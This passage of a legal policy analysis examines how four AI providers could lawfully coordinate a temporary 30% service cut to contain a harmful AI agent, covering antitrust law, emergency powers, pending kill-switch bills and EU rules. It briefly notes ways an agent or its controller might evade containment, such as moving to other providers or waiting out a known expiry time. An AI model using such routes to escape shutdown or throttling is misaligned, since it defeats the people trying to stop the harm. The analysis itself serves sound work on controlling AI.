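Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the four could agree openly on the 30% cut and have a defense against suits by American customers or states, but not against European claims.

Setting up FEMA's pandemic agreement took about 48 times as long as this throttle would last, so the providers would need an approved plan in advance. An official could then start the cut within hours.

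The plan would have to cover what happens when the time runs out. Suppose the plan allows one 72-hour cut, nobody has authority to extend it, and at hour 70 the monitor reports that the agent is still active at two providers. A provider that continues the cut into hour 73 is acting outside the approved scope and loses its defense for that hour. The plan should name an official who can extend the cut, and it should limit each extension and require a new review of the evidence every time.

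The Attorney General would also have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would work. That finding would be harder to make if the agent could switch to a fifth provider or to a model that anyone can download and run, because a cut by these four might then inconvenience their customers without slowing the agent much. The sponsor would want evidence that the agent depended on these particular models, for example because the alternatives could not break into the networks it was attacking.

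### A binding order and the powers behind it

If the government issued a binding order for each provider to cut service by 30%, the providers would not need an agreement. *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* protects companies that merely obey, and Felstead likewise thinks that complying with a legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy. Customers who wanted the service restored would have to challenge the government's power to issue the order, which is patchy in the United States.

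The Defense Production Act's ordering powers are meant for shortages, so they could help against this agent only indirectly. If Congress keeps them in force, the government could place a priority contract for computing to hunt the agent, and the provider would have to fill it before serving other customers. Those customers might then get less computing, but total output would not fall, and the agent would lose capacity only if its accounts were among those that had to wait.

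Emergency economic powers are broader, but they apply mostly to foreigners. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors kept it in force. The Act also shields from liability anyone who relies on such an order in good faith. If the agent's accounts belonged to a foreign group, the President could probably order the providers to stop serving that group, but the Act would not cover a 30% cut for customers in Ohio.

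The Act also has an exception for "informational materials", which providers or customers might argue covers a model's answers. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of that exception.

Export controls have already interrupted AI service. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial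 Intelligence Act* calls the restrictions ad hoc and cites them as an example of the uncertainty that results without a clear statute.

Because the June controls concerned one company, its decision to suspend American users raised no question of an agreement. Four providers under similar orders could each decide separately to do the same. If they instead agreed to suspend American users, the orders would not protect that part of the cut, because under *Continental Ore* companies are protected only for what the government directed.

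### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to require pauses. By early December, there were several bills that would give officials some power to stop a model, but none had passed.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, comes closest to authorizing a throttle. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that a "covered incident" has occurred, the bill allows an emergency order requiring "the covered entity at issue" to respond in proportion to the danger. The listed responses include stopping the model, ending users' access, and suspending a risky account or pattern of use.

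Throttling is not on that list. It appears elsewhere in the bill, among graduated measures the department must consider when it writes rules on the shutdown abilities companies need. An emergency order could probably still require a 30% cut, because the listed responses are only examples and a cut is milder than most of them.

Whether the agent's conduct counts as a covered incident depends on who controls the agent. An incident includes a model pursuing a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend, so a runaway agent would qualify. If criminals run the agent, they intend what it does, so a court would have to decide whether they are its operators or merely users. If they are operators, the government might have to rely on another part of the definition, which covers conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.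 A cautious official might then have to wait for the damage to accumulate.

The words "at issue" leave another gap. The Secretary could issue orders to all four providers here because the agent is running at each of them. A fifth provider that the agent had not yet reached would be hard to include, even though the agent would go there next.

In other respects the bill suits a short emergency. A provider could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. A 72-hour cut would usually be over by then. The department would verify compliance itself, so the providers would have no reason to check on one another. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $60 million over three days. But the provider would have to notify affected users as far as practicable, which could alert whoever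 controls the agent.

The bill has no antitrust clause. It doesn't need one if the Secretary sets each provider's cut separately, but a clause would help if officials wanted the companies to meet and plan together.

Hashim and colleagues compare three broader proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a different bill from his antitrust exemption, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That would do little about an agent already running on a released model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

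Its sponsors describe that power as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The final text should explicitly allow the Secretary to order a partial cut. If officials could only halt a model or leave it alone, they might hesitate to act, because a halt would cut off all service to hospitals and businesses at once.

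The third proposal is the FRONTIER Act. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* lists an emergency authority among the bill's main parts. The original July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent that stole from thousands of companies might never reach either threshold in any one incident. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

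Amodei's outline for legislation would not fill the gap, because the speed limits and pacing it proposes apply to how fast companies develop AI. A company could obey them and still serve the harmful agent at full capacity.

Any of these bills that fails to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that AI legislation must also survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A power limited to short emergencies may be more likely to become law than a licensing system, but providers cannot count on it.

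### European market restrictions

The EU already has a power of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request under Article 93 of the AI Act that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's normal procedure is too slow for this emergency. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it must normally allow at least ten working days for a response before it acts. It can shorten that period in urgent cases, and would have to here.

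The European defense of compulsion requires that a provider have little real choice, and a request backed by a large fine probably meets that test. The Commission should still address a separate decision to each of the four providers, stating the cut and the 72 hours, so that they do not have to agree on the figures among themselves.

### Testing the safeguards

Providers would probably offer four safeguards to show that the throttle was not a cartel: frozen prices, an expiry time, no exchange of customer data, and cuts limited to risky uses. None would make a direct agreement lawful under the per se rule. They matter where a judge or official must decide whether the cut was necessary and what it was for, as under the rule of reason, the Schiff bill or a section 708 approval.

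**Frozen prices.** Under a frozen subscription fee, customers still pay full price for less service, which a refund would fix more directly. For a subscriber who pays $20 a month, three days of service cost $2, so a 30% cut over those days is worth 60 cents. If a provider credited that amount automatically, it would keep no gain from the cut and customers would have little overcharge to claim, though a business might have lost far more in missed work.

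Each provider should set its refund policy independently, since a joint policy is an agreement about price. Providers also should not expect an official to impose a price freeze under the Defense Production Act, because section 104 rules out price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution.

**An expiry time.** A 72-hour limit caps the damages and gives the providers little time to get used to selling less. Repeated renewals would undo both benefits, so each extension should require new evidence. A provider that clears the agent from its accounts sooner, say after 30 hours, should be free to restore service immediately. A promise to wait for the other three would protect their sales without helping to contain the agent, unless the agent could return by using the restored capacity. The provider's own security staff or the monitor could check for that risk.

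If providers publish the time a cut will expire, whoever controls the agent could shut the agent down for three days and then restart it. Providers could reduce that risk by announcing the maximum length of the cut without saying when they expect to end it.

**No exchange of customer data.** Felstead lists customer-specific data among the information that can help competitors collude. But a complete ban on sharing it would defeat the purpose of this throttle, which is to find one agent's accounts at four companies. The providers need to know whether the same stolen card or network address appears at several of them.

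They could send those details to the monitor, which would tell each provider only which of its own accounts matched. Many innocent customers also buy from two providers, so the comparison should start from accounts that somebody has already flagged as suspicious. Otherwise each company would receive a list of the customers it shares with its rivals, which its sales staff would want. Exchanging scrambled email addresses directly would not be enough, because a company could scramble its own customers' addresses in the same way and look for matches.

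**Cuts limited to risky uses.** This safeguard would do the most good. The harmful agent uses 2% of the computing, so if the 30% cut falls evenly on everyone, other customers bear 98% of the lost service and the agent keeps 70% of its capacity. Suppose instead that the providers suspend only long-running agents that can reach outside computers. If those make up 10% of all computing but include 90% of the harmful agent's work, the narrower cut stops that 90%.

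| Cut | Total service lost | Share of the harmful agent's work stopped | Service lost by other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 30% | 30% | 30% | 29.4% |
| Risky agents only | 10% | 90% | 8.2% |

The second row uses invented figures and assumes that the agent can't disguise itself quickly. Still, if sued, the providers would need to explain why they had chosen the broad cut. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would allow the government to order a narrow suspension like this, since it lists accounts and patterns of use.

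A narrow cut can harm competition by shutting out competitors. The big providers sell their own agents, and smaller companies build competing agents on the providers' models. If the four, citing security, suspended outside companies' agents but kept their own running, the plaintiffs could allege a boycott. The rule should apply to every agent with the same access, including the providers' own, unless security records justify treating some differently.

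### The seven arrangements compared

The table assumes that Congress has passed none of these bills and that the providers did nothing beyond the cut, such as agreeing on prices or dividing up customers.

| Arrangement | Agreement among providers? | Likely US standard | Best defense | Who could still sue | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone after an alert | No | Section 1 does not apply | Independent decision | Customers, for breach of contract | Hours |
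| One announces, others follow | No, unless the announcement was an accepted offer | Section 1 does not apply | Conscious parallelism | Customers, for breach of contract; the FTC, over an invitation | Hours |
| Separate contracts with one monitor | Disputed | Per se rule or rule of reason | Each cut depends only on that provider's accounts | Customers, states, federal agencies | Weeks or months, then minutes |
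| Direct pact | Yes | Probably per se rule | Novel security operation (weak) | Customers, states, federal agencies | Hours |
| Federal request | No, if each answers separately | Section 1 does not apply; probably per se rule if they agreed | Independent response to the request | Customers and states; federal case unlikely | Hours |
| Approved voluntary agreement | Yes | Section 708 defense | Compliance with the approved plan | Customers and states, subject to the defense; European claimants | Months, or hours if prepared |
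| Binding order | No | Section 1 does not apply to what the order requires | Government compulsion | Customers, mainly against the government; European claimants if the order does not require the cut there | Hours, where the legal power exists |
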